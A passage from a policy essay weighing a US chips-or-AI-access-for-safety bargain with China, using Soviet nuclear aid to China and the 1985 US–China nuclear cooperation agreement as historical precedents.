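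How an offer is presented still matters, even when the offer is a sale. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had begun to discourage purchases. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the regulators also had security worries and a domestic chip industry to protect.

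The third premise holds only if a leader of developing countries cannot also be one of them, and China has claimed for decades to be both. When the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, Iraq's representative spoke for the "Group of 77 and China", according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (Pan, 2025), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The representative called for fair access to AI and full participation by developing countries. In July 2026 Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI". Having used this language, China could describe an end to American restrictions as a victory for every developing country, including itself. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, came close to making that case for China at the Security Council in September, when it warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

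China's conduct at the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows more clearly how it uses its developing-country status. WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, a status that lets them claim special and differential treatment, such as smaller tariff cuts or more time to apply new rules. In September 2025 Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations. Chinese officials immediately added that China was still a developing country and would keep the status. The United States had objected for years to the world's second-largest economy claiming these concessions, so China gave up future benefits that were becoming harder to defend.

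Both sides of the argument can cite the WTO decision. Beijing still calls itself a developing country, so it evidently does not find the name humiliating. But it was willing to stop asking for favours that richer countries grant to poorer ones, and an American package of discounted model access would be such a favour. The decision therefore supports the argument where an offer looks like aid, but not where it consists of trade.

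The fourth premise is the weakest, because it makes status outweigh any possible gain. It is more plausible to count the loss of status as part of C, on the right-hand side of the test. This doesn't change the result for ordinary model access, which the near-peer in the illustration refused by a wide margin even without counting status. The scarce offer succeeded by only 8 points, so adding 9 points to C for lost status would make the near-peer refuse it. Status is therefore most likely to matter in a deal that Beijing would otherwise narrowly accept, such as one over chips. A US administration could avoid most of this loss of status by describing the deal as an exchange between equals, which requires no additional chips but would be harder to defend in Congress.

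### China as a joint provider

If status can count against an offer, the United States might also use it to make an offer more attractive. It could invite China to join it as a recognised equal in supplying AI to poorer countries, in return for safety commitments. Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, has said he is sure that China would welcome American participation in its capacity-building. He is quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* as saying that not everything needs a geopolitical reading.

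China and the United States have cooperated to help other countries before, on a small scale and without either giving up anything it valued. From 2012 they jointly trained Afghan diplomats, and they later ran an agricultural project together in Timor-Leste. On AI, China co-sponsored the American-led UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, and the United States supported China's resolution that July.

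A serious offer would have to go further, such as by having the United States and China jointly chair a programme under the UN, which China's 2025 plan names as the main channel for AI governance. The two countries could divide the work according to their resources. American companies could provide remote access to compute, which keeps the chips under American control, while both countries contributed open-weight models and teachers. China would have an equal say in which countries and projects the programme supported. In return, it might promise that Chinese developers would test models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights, and withhold any that failed.

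That promise would be worth having. The House chairmen write that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found it could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Poorer countries with weak cyber defences would be among the likely victims, so a provider of AI to those countries has its own reason to accept the restriction.

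How much Beijing would give up for the role is less certain. The role would bring American recognition, which China cannot give itself, and would create little dependence, because Chinese programmes would continue if the Americans left. It might also bring China into contact with governments that have stayed out of WAICO. But China can already act as a provider without permission, so it would gain only what recognition adds. Beijing would also have to share credit and control with a rival in countries where it now leads alone. Xue welcomed the United States to join China's effort, not to design one with China as an equal. A joint programme would require more concessions from Washington if it were run from Shanghai, and from Beijing if it were run from New York.

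Washington has stronger reasons to refuse. According to Basu, its AI Action Plan largely confines diplomacy to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use the "American AI stack", including its chips. A programme that distributed Chinese models would work against that aim. The developing countries that received them are also future customers, and Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University told Eco-Business that WAICO could give Chinese firms a first-mover advantage in these markets. If the giver counts its rival's gains as its own losses, as in Grieco's model, it loses even by granting recognition that requires no money. For this reason, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare benefit sharing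 to foreign aid as a form of rivalry for influence.

American officials would also have to defend the programme's contents. Basu warns that Chinese language models, wherever people use them, may censor material on subjects such as the right to protest. The House chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of having copied American models through fraudulent accounts, and a joint programme would give those developers' models an American endorsement. In practice, the American government cannot simply promise the best American models, because private companies own them, and it closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

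President Trump's current public position leaves little room for the idea. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two months later in Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His administration has been more flexible in private. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the two governments held talks on AI that September. But those talks concerned dangers to the two countries themselves, and Bessent's proposal did not include assistance to others.

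An easier way to recognise China as a provider would be to keep the two assistance programmes separate and ask both governments to follow the same rules about what they supply. Nuclear exporters have done this since the 1970s through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for their sales. China joined as a supplier in 2004 and accepted the group's rules without being offered aid. It then built more reactors for Pakistan, which the rules would ordinarily have forbidden, arguing that an earlier agreement already covered them.

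## What did China learn from the end of Soviet nuclear aid?

China's nuclear industry began with foreign aid. From 1955 the Soviet Union gave China a research reactor, industrial plants and training, and in 1957 it promised a sample atomic bomb. But it withheld the bomb in 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. More than any other single experience, this one may have taught Beijing to expect a low p and a high D from foreign technology.

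### Five years of aid

Mao Zedong wanted nuclear weapons before anyone had offered to help him build them, and he raised the subject when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China, and offered a small research reactor instead. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to describe what happened next.

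On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China would succeed with Soviet help, but could also succeed alone. Five days later the two governments agreed to prospect for uranium in China, which would sell its surplus to the Soviet Union. An agreement that April added the research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. Another in August 1956 covered nuclear plants and laboratories. All three agreements were officially for peaceful purposes.

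Moscow began helping China with weapons in 1957. When senior colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev that June, Mao quickly backed him. On 15 October the two governments signed an accord on defence technology. The Soviet Union agreed to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, uranium gas to start the enrichment, and missiles. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes the promise of a model bomb more cautiously, as Mao's understanding of the accord. But in April 1958 Khrushchev assured Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that the model would come soon, so the Chinese had good reason to count on it.

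Much of the aid was out of date. The first missiles, which arrived in December 1957, were improved copies of the German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Soviet weapons specialists could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, one of the programme's leaders, complained that Moscow wanted China to copy its third-line equipment. The missiles were still valuable to China because it had none of its own, but older AI models would not have the same value today because China already has its own models.

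In return for Soviet nuclear aid, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals while it pursued its own bomb. But Shen and Xia recount that China did not answer a Soviet request in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons. When Moscow asked about the spread of nuclear weapons the next year, China replied that it expected the equipment it had been promised. The aid gained Moscow public support, which was easy for China to give, but it did not lead China to show restraint.

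### The letter and the withdrawal

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting its Soviet ally. It then delayed handing over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and the missile arrived without its heat-seeking sensor. Soviet officials meanwhile kept finding reasons to delay sending the bomb model, including faults in the storeroom China had built for it. According to a later Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year.

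On 26 June 1959 a Soviet diplomat gave Zhou the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated six days earlier. The Committee said that the Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that China was getting a sample bomb. It put off a decision on the bomb for about two years. In the meantime, it said, Soviet experts would go on helping China build a nuclear industry, and Soviet nuclear weapons would protect China. Moscow was now citing talks that China had no part in as its reason for withholding what it had promised.

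The rest of the aid ended over the following year. Soviet officials slowed deliveries and forbade their experts to share key data. The last nuclear experts left by 23 August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. According to Hui Zhang's *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (2024), China named its first atomic bomb "device 596" after the year and month of the letter. The bomb exploded on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev fell from power. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa 2019) reports that Zhou called the explosion a farewell firework for Khrushchev.

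### What the cut-off cost China

The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 industrial projects, of which nine were complete in September 1960. Another nine had to close because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived, but one of the most important plants was nearly ready. The table shows what the programme had and lacked at that point. It combines JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today: Nuclear Industry'* (1988), an American translation of China's official nuclear history, with Zhang's account of the bomb design.

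| What a bomb required | Position when the aid ended | What China did next |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Enrichment plant at Lanzhou basically complete | Produced it from 14 January 1964 |
| Uranium gas for the plant | Promised by Moscow, so China had no production of its own | Made it in a simple facility from December 1960 |
| Plutonium, the alternative to uranium | Reactor had only its concrete base | Suspended the work to concentrate on uranium |
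| Bomb design | Soviet lectures in 1958, but no sample bomb | Completed a preliminary design in March 1963 |

China also kept the people the Soviets had trained. When the Soviet scientist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived at Beijing's Institute of Physics in May 1957, it had about 60 nuclear physicists. When he left in November 1959, the number of specialists had grown to 6,000, according to Shen and Xia, presumably including technicians.

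Historians disagree about how much Soviet aid helped China's nuclear program. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and argues that the aid became a hindrance, because Moscow failed to deliver some items and was vague about others. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *China Builds the Bomb*, the 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, argues that Soviet help was critical at first but that the Chinese did most of the work without it.

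Ichikawa challenges the official Chinese account that China built its bomb alone. He cites letters in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet nuclear programme, and senior officials urged their government to export more nuclear technology to China. He also describes a uranium-separation machine with 250 tons of electromagnets that Soviet engineers took apart in Moscow and sent to China. The delivery is better evidence of Soviet help than the letters, which show what Kurchatov and the officials wanted but not what Khrushchev later allowed.

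Part of this disagreement comes from failing to distinguish how long China would have taken to build a bomb without any Soviet aid from how long it would have taken if the aid had continued. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the cut-off may have slowed it considerably.

The Soviet letter allows a rough estimate of the delay. In June 1959 Soviet experts thought China needed at least two more years, or until mid-1961, to produce material for a bomb. China first produced highly enriched uranium two and a half years after that. The cut-off cannot explain the whole gap, because China was also in an economic crisis, which forced it to put off its nuclear submarine. On the other hand, Moscow had a reason to exaggerate how long China needed, since it was arguing that a postponement would do no harm.

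The cut-off had less effect on the hydrogen bomb. China first tested one on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic explosion, a shorter interval than for any of the other four nuclear powers. Zhang writes that China developed the bomb without foreign help. Its designers had spent about a year studying a Soviet "layer-cake" design, in which layers of fusion fuel alternate with uranium, before concluding that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

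Historians also disagree about why Moscow ended the aid. Victor Gobarev, whose account Shen and Xia dispute, thought that Khrushchev gave it out of revolutionary idealism and stopped when he realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Roland Timerbaev, whom they also cite, attributes the decision to fear that China would drag Moscow into a war with the West. Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev gave the aid in return for Mao's political support in 1954 and 1957, and no longer needed that support once he was secure at home. They add that the shelling of Jinmen then convinced him that Mao was too reckless to help.

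If Shen and Xia are right, p depended largely on Soviet domestic politics, which China could not control. The Iran nuclear agreement later proved similarly vulnerable to American politics. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, considered the cut-off a blunder because it came too late to stop China from building the bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

### Self-reliance, from the bomb to AI

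In July 1959 Zhou told the officials in charge of the programme that China would "use our own hands and start from the very beginning", and he allowed eight years for the work. That November, Nie submitted a report on materials for the new weapons, in which he recommended that China rely mainly on its own efforts and seek foreign aid only as a secondary source.

Nie had held much the same view before the cut-off. In October 1956, disappointed by a Soviet offer of little more than training, he told colleagues that missile research would go ahead with or without Soviet aid, and that they should meanwhile prepare to negotiate for more. The cut-off therefore strengthened an existing policy, whose most famous success was the 1964 test.

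Chinese writers on technology now recall the success of the nuclear and space effort more than the Soviet betrayal. They usually call the effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite", after the nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite it produced. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) uses its history to argue for self-reliance in the technologies that matter most to national power. *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) presents the effort's "whole-nation system" as an example for today. Under that system, the state directed ministries, universities, research academies and local bodies to work on a single goal.

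Chinese writing about chips seems to mention the Soviet cut-off only rarely. The closest examples invoke the Mao era more generally. In April 2018, when the United States was threatening to limit technology ties, Xi Jinping toured high-tech sites, called for self-reliance and praised China's Cold War achievements, according to New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018). The tour included a chip factory in Wuhan, as Zhang Yunbi (2018) reported in *President: Strive for high-tech self-reliance*. After the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, a 2019 essay from the Chinese website Utopia, translated by Red Sails as *Emergency Measures*, recommended that the company follow the Mao-era strategy for developing computers.

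Arguments for making chips at home more often start from American restrictions than from the end of Soviet aid. Lu Feng's *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* urges Chinese chip companies to buy from and sell to each other, and Lu expects US controls to make that decision easier for them. Chinese authors have little need to cite a grievance from 1959 when they have such recent ones. Chinese officials may also see little point in reminding Russia, now a close partner, of how it once treated China.

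Xi's statements on self-reliance predate the American chip controls of 2022. In February 2015 he told researchers in Xi'an that China could not get core technology by begging for it, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He applied the same policy to AI at a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance, mastery of high-end chips and basic software, and an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also wanted to use a new version of the whole-nation system, the method that Jiang credits with building the bomb.

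The Politburo summary does not mention the Soviet Union. It also does not rule out foreign technology, since Xi called for broad international cooperation on AI. His remarks are good evidence that Beijing wants to be able to do without foreign suppliers, but they do not show what it would accept in the meantime.

### Refusing and substituting

The Soviet Union cut China off once, but China's later conduct does not support the inference that it will refuse every benefit the giver can withdraw. Such benefits include model access, remote access to compute and most chip sales, which need a continuing supply. A Chinese embassy report of February 1960, written months after the Soviet letter and cited by Shen and Xia, complained that Moscow was ignoring, delaying or declining requests for nuclear help, so China was evidently still making them. After the split, China also kept up with nuclear research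 through exchanges with British scientists.

China imported far more foreign technology after its economic reforms began in 1978. It even bought American reactor technology, although the Soviet Union had earlier cut off its nuclear aid. Lu Xicheng (2023), a computer scientist, writes that many Chinese companies grew by importing technology and products from developed countries, quickly learning to manufacture with them, and selling the results cheaply abroad. He warns that foreign governments can now cut off the technology these companies depend on.

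China continued to depend heavily on imported chips after a serious warning in 2018, when the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Li Guojie (2018), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, responded that China was spending more than $260 billion a year on imported chips and could not replace them all, nor did it need to. He wanted China to concentrate on the critical chips that a foreign government could choke its industry by withholding.

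These purchases don't prove that China would accept a political bargain. Companies bought most of the technology commercially, and Beijing made no safety commitment in return, so C was close to zero. Few buyers before 2018 expected a sudden ban, so their estimate of p stayed high. The record after 1978 shows that China will accept revocable supplies when they are useful and come without conditions, but it is weaker evidence about how China would respond to an offer with conditions.

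China has usually responded with substitution, accepting foreign help while building a replacement for it, rather than refusing the help. Nie's order of priority in 1959 was one example. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* describes a later case at a car plant in Shenyang, which relied on American driverless vehicles to move parts until the United States tightened its export rules. In 1993 Chinese researchers supplied a driverless vehicle they had developed themselves.

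Chinese policy still combines self-reliance with openness to foreign cooperation. In a 2018 speech to China's leading scientists, Xi complained that foreigners still controlled key technologies, including high-end chips, and that China was not planning enough for open scientific cooperation. In *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise want China to overcome its dependence on foreign chips, software and equipment over the next decade while keeping its industry open to the world. Beijing has recently discouraged some purchases of American chips, which comes closer to refusing foreign technology.

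The difference matters to anyone designing an offer. If China refuses, there is no deal. If it substitutes, there may be a deal, but the inducement loses value as the replacement improves. In the earlier illustration, the near-peer accepted a scarce offer worth 100 when A was 30, p was 0.9, C was 40 and D was 15. Suppose that its own industry adds three points a year to A, and that D shrinks in proportion to V − A, because a country with a better substitute loses less from a cut-off. The near-peer then continues to benefit only while

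0.9 × (100 − A) > 40 + 15 × (100 − A) / 70

This holds until A reaches about 41.7, so the near-peer would have a reason to leave after about four years. To get a longer commitment, an American government would have to offer more over time or ask for something that became easier for China to provide.

The form of the help also affects how quickly the recipient can replace it. The Soviet Union supplied factories and training, which let China continue alone after 1960. Chinese engineers would learn much less about making their own chips from remote access to American ones, so the United States would keep its leverage for longer. A government planning to replace American chips with its own would therefore prefer chipmaking equipment and the knowledge of how to use it.

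## Did the 1985 US–China nuclear agreement win nonproliferation commitments?

In 1985 the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China, but Congress blocked the sales until the president certified that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. No president did so until 1998, after China had made several new promises about its nuclear exports. This is a closer precedent for a chips-for-safety deal than Soviet aid is, because by then China had its own bombs and reactors and could buy more reactors from other suppliers.

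### Thirteen years from signature to operation

Negotiations on the 123 agreement began in 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* describes two disputes that slowed them. American law required China to obtain US consent before enriching nuclear material from the United States or reprocessing it (separating plutonium from used fuel), and China saw this as infringing its sovereignty. China also refused IAEA inspection of its American purchases, so the two sides settled for exchanges of information and visits by US officials. Energy Secretary John Herrington and Vice Premier Li Peng signed the agreement on 23 July 1985.

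Many members of Congress distrusted China's promises. Premier Zhao Ziyang had declared in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, but in May, Senator Alan Cranston reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected weapons facility in Pakistan. Some of the newer assurances existed only in a classified summary by the American negotiator, Richard Kennedy. Representative Edward Markey said Chinese officials had nodded at the summary but declined to sign it.

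Congress therefore attached conditions. Public Law 99-183, which President Reagan signed in December 1985, let the agreement take effect but allowed no exports until the president certified three things:

- The visits and exchanges of information would be an effective way to ensure that China used American nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes.
- China had provided more information about its nonproliferation policies, and was not breaching the American law that forbids nuclear exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons.
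- The United States could still refuse a Chinese request to reprocess American fuel, although the agreement obliged it to consider such requests favourably.

Congress would then have 30 days of continuous session in which to object.

Neither Reagan nor his successor, George H. W. Bush, made the certification. China was building a secret reactor for Algeria, outside IAEA inspection, while it was negotiating with Washington, as Paul Leventhal, president of the Nuclear Control Institute, told the House Committee on International Relations in October 1997 (*Implementation of the U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 1998). After the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation. The suspension became law in February 1990. Before it could be lifted, the president also had to certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal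 assurances" that it was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

Howard Diamond's *Clinton Moves to Implement Sino-U.S. Nuclear Agreement* reports that the agreement lay dormant until China raised the subject in 1995. The talks lasted more than two and a half years and ended on 29 October 1997, the day President Clinton received President Jiang Zemin at the White House. On 12 January 1998, Clinton made the certifications and declared that ending the Tiananmen suspension was in the national interest (*Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). Congress did not pass a law to block the agreement before its review period ended on 18 March, and the agreement came into operation almost thirteen years after Reagan had submitted it.

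### What each side wanted

Robert Einhorn, the deputy assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave the fullest official account in his February 1998 testimony to the House, *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*. He listed four American goals and what China had done about each.

| American goal | What China did |
|---|---|
| End Chinese help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and its uninspected nuclear facilities | Pledged in May 1996 not to assist uninspected facilities in any country |
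| Reduce China's nuclear cooperation with Iran, even under inspection | Suspended the sale of two power reactors, cancelled a uranium conversion plant, and promised to start no new projects |
| Establish effective Chinese controls on nuclear exports | Issued a directive in May 1997 and regulations that September, and promised final rules on dual-use goods by mid-1998 |
| Bring China into international export control groups | Joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 |

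The Zangger Committee is a group of nuclear suppliers that belong to the NPT and keep a common list of goods requiring inspection. Its members need only ensure that inspectors can monitor the goods they supply and the facility that uses them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not yet joined, has since 1992 asked for more. Its members are supposed to sell only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. (China also applied to the equivalent group for missile technology, which turned it down.)

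China's promise on Iran went furthest beyond what the NPT required. Iran was a member and accepted full-scope safeguards, so the treaty allowed China to sell it civilian reactors. The other promises brought China closer to rules that most suppliers already followed.

In return, China wanted permission to buy American nuclear equipment and technology for a large expansion of nuclear power. The agreement made China eligible for these exports but did not guarantee them, because each sale still needed a licence. Beijing also insisted that the agreement come into force before the two governments began official cooperation on issues such as nuclear security. American companies wanted the deal at least as much, and lobbied Congress for access to a market they thought could be worth $50 billion.

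China did not need American reactors to carry out its plans. By 1997 it was buying reactors from France, Russia and Canada and building one of its own design. Einhorn warned Congress that if Washington delayed further, China might leave American companies out and buy from countries that asked for less. China had good alternatives, so A in the earlier test was fairly high. For China to accept the commitments, American reactors had to be better than those alternatives, or the commitments had to demand little of China.

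### Why did China agree?

The offer of reactors cannot explain the change by itself, because it had been available since 1985 and China kept helping Pakistan's weapons programme for years after signing. Einhorn was also defending a policy before a sceptical committee, so he had reason to credit the talks with steps that China might have taken anyway.

China's May 1996 pledge owes at least as much to a threat as to the nuclear agreement. Early that year, Washington learned that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States froze all new loans for China from its Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, for the three months it took to settle the dispute. Beijing then promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. Talks on the nuclear agreement were already under way, which also gave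 China a reason to settle, but the timing of the pledge fits the dispute over the magnets and loans better than the prospect of buying reactors.

China was also changing its own policy in the 1990s. After acceding to the NPT, it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. None of these was a condition of the nuclear agreement. A country that had accepted them might well have eventually adopted export controls and joined the Zangger Committee without the promise of reactors. But according to the Rising Powers Initiative, Evan Medeiros's book *Reluctant Restraint* finds that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting role in the shift, partly by helping China see the dangers of proliferation. If so, it is hard to separate the effect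 of outside pressure from that of China's own change of view.

A change of view explains the promise on Iran less well. Chinese officials kept saying that efforts to stop the spread of weapons should not interfere with peaceful nuclear trade, and China continued such trade with Pakistan and India. The Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of official statements from 1981 to 1997, contains direct evidence for the inducement. On the day of the summit, a senior American official told reporters that Clinton had insisted on an assurance about Iran and that there could be no certification without it.

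But China may have given up little by ending its nuclear trade with Iran. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute pointed out two days after the summit that Iran could not pay for the two power reactors. China and Iran also disagreed about the reactors' design and location, and Chinese officials told Washington in September 1995 that the deal was suspended. Eisenstadt thought Iran's finances had done more than American pressure to limit cooperation. He could not say why China had cancelled the uranium conversion plant, which had greater military value than the reactors. He thought the promise's main effect was to make it risky for China to resume sales if Iran's finances recovered.

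The summit best explains the timing. It was the first formal meeting of its kind in the United States for twelve years, and the Clinton administration considered making the certification its centrepiece. China joined the Zangger Committee thirteen days before the summit, and the two sides exchanged their final written communications on Iran on the day of the summit. Both Jiang and Clinton wanted the visit to succeed. Kenneth Adelman, who had supported the 1985 agreement as Reagan's arms control director, warned the October hearing that American presidents are tempted to make policy concessions so that summits succeed.

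Chinese officials also had a way to comply without appearing to give in. The assurance on Iran was in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. Four days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman said there was no question of an assurance because China had no nuclear cooperation with Iran. Two projects were still under way, a small research reactor and a factory for fuel-rod casings. China had likewise denied selling the ring magnets, then promised not to assist the kind of facility that received them. A country worried about its status may find such a promise easier to make if the other side does not demand that it publicly admit what it did.

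The evidence suggests the agreement deserves some credit for China's promise on Iran, and for making China put its export controls in writing by a particular date. It deserves less credit for the pledge on Pakistan, which followed the freeze on loans. Kemenade (2009) calls the 1997 deal a "grand bargain" that ended Chinese support for Iran's nuclear programme, but adds that Russia then took over as the main supplier. Even where the agreement changed China's behaviour, it did not cut Iran off from foreign nuclear technology.

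### Objections and compliance

Opponents in Congress thought Washington had asked for too little. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House Committee on International Relations, wanted China to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group first. At the committee's second hearing, in February 1998, he noted that China's new export rules contained no penalties and that China would not let American officials check how buyers used sensitive goods.

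Administration officials replied that demanding full-scope safeguards would have ended the talks. China would have had to stop its peaceful nuclear trade with Pakistan and India, which it had said it would not do. According to Diamond, Gary Samore of the National Security Council called the demand a deal-breaker that would have jeopardised the main American goal of ending China's nuclear trade with Iran.

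The exemption for inspected trade left a possible loophole. Leventhal suspected that China was sending an inspected power reactor in Pakistan about four tons more heavy water each year than the reactor needed. (Heavy water is a form of water that some reactors use to sustain the nuclear reaction.) Pakistan was also completing an uninspected reactor at Khushab that could produce plutonium for weapons. By Leventhal's estimates, Khushab needed 5 to 15 tons of heavy water to start, which the surplus could have supplied in about one to four years. At the second hearing, Einhorn said that China would be in breach if it supplied Khushab directly, and that if Pakistan diverted inspected supplies, Washington would take the matter up with Beijing and the IAEA.

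Adelman had changed his mind about the agreement because of China's record. He quoted the CIA director's finding that China was still Pakistan's primary source of nuclear-related equipment and a key supplier to Iran in the second half of 1996, after the May pledge. That pledge allowed trade with inspected facilities, and China made its promise on Iran only a year later, so the finding does not prove that China had broken its word. But it shows how much nuclear trade could continue under the pledge.

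Robert Gallucci, a former State Department official, agreed that full-scope safeguards were desirable but opposed adding them at the last moment, saying that the United States would be moving the goalposts. Einhorn used the same argument against members who also wanted China to stop selling missiles, since the laws of 1985 and 1990 tied certification only to China's nuclear record. He added that if the United States did not keep its side of the bargain, China would be reluctant to accept proposals on anything else. The pending certification may still have helped a little with missiles. Eight days after Clinton sent it to Congress, China's defence minister told the American defence secretary that sales of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran would end, something Chinese officials had already told Albright.

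China seems to have kept the promise on Iran for a long time, despite early doubts. MEES's *Iran Denies Halt In Nuclear Cooperation With China* reported in March 1998 that Iran denied halting nuclear cooperation with China. It also cited a Washington Post story that the Clinton administration had persuaded China to withhold a delivery. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no nuclear cooperation with Iran by the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

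China's wider record is worse. As of 2015, American officials still complained that Chinese companies sold missile parts and dual-use goods to Iran and North Korea, though they no longer thought that the Chinese government directed the sales. One told the Senate that Beijing lacked the political commitment to enforce its export controls. The US government considered China's later reactors in Pakistan inconsistent with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, but they were under IAEA inspection and so did not break the 1996 pledge. China had the most success keeping the promise that was narrow and easy to check, and the least with controls that required Beijing to police thousands of private companies.

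### From four reactors to a rival industry

China waited a long time for its reward, access to US nuclear technology. By April 2000 the US Energy Department had held up 16 applications to export such technology. Washington wanted a general assurance that China would not pass it to other countries, but China would give assurances only case by case. The two governments did not settle this until September 2003. In the meantime, the first nuclear export licence that the State Department reported to Congress under a new disclosure law was for tantalite, a metal ore.

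The large sale came in 2007, ten years after the summit, when Westinghouse agreed to supply four AP1000s, its most advanced reactor, for an announced $8 billion. The AP1000 uses gravity and natural circulation to cool the reactor in an accident, so it depends less on pumps and outside power. Westinghouse also agreed to transfer the technology so that Chinese firms could eventually build the reactors themselves.

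China received a licence to use and modify Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design at home. It could not export close copies without Westinghouse, but it could develop a larger version and sell it to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to American export law. China used this right to design the CAP1400. According to the Congressional Research Service, few people before the transfer thought China had a reactor that could compete in world markets.

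Westinghouse expected its share of the work to shrink, because the same thing had happened in South Korea. American companies supplied parts worth several hundred million dollars per reactor under a mid-1980s deal there, but only about $100 million per reactor by 2006. With the AP1000, China again followed its policy of buying foreign technology while preparing to replace it, and this time Westinghouse agreed in the contract to help China do so.

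Washington began restricting the trade in 2018, three years after Congress allowed a new 30-year agreement to go ahead. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials presume approval for parts for AP1000s and their Chinese copies. They presume denial for any part unique to the CAP1400, for China's own Hualong One reactor, and for anything going to the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Group. The stated objection to the two Chinese designs is that they compete directly with US industry. Officials also presumed denial for technology transfers that had not begun by January 2018. In *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*, the Nuclear Energy Institute expected little effect on the AP1000, and all four AP1000 reactors were already supplying electricity.

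The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) reports that in September 2021 the commission also stopped shipments of radioactive material and deuterium to China General Nuclear, citing national security amid concern about China's growing nuclear arsenal. In New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, a State Department official who worked on both nuclear agreements and export controls described the history of cooperation with China as a source of "painful lessons".

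Around June 2025 the Commerce Department also suspended licences to sell equipment for Chinese nuclear plants, affecting business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, could not establish whether this was part of the trade war, but the suspension coincided with new limits on jet engines, ethane and chip design software. Washington relaxed those limits by early July but kept the nuclear suspension, according to Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC*.

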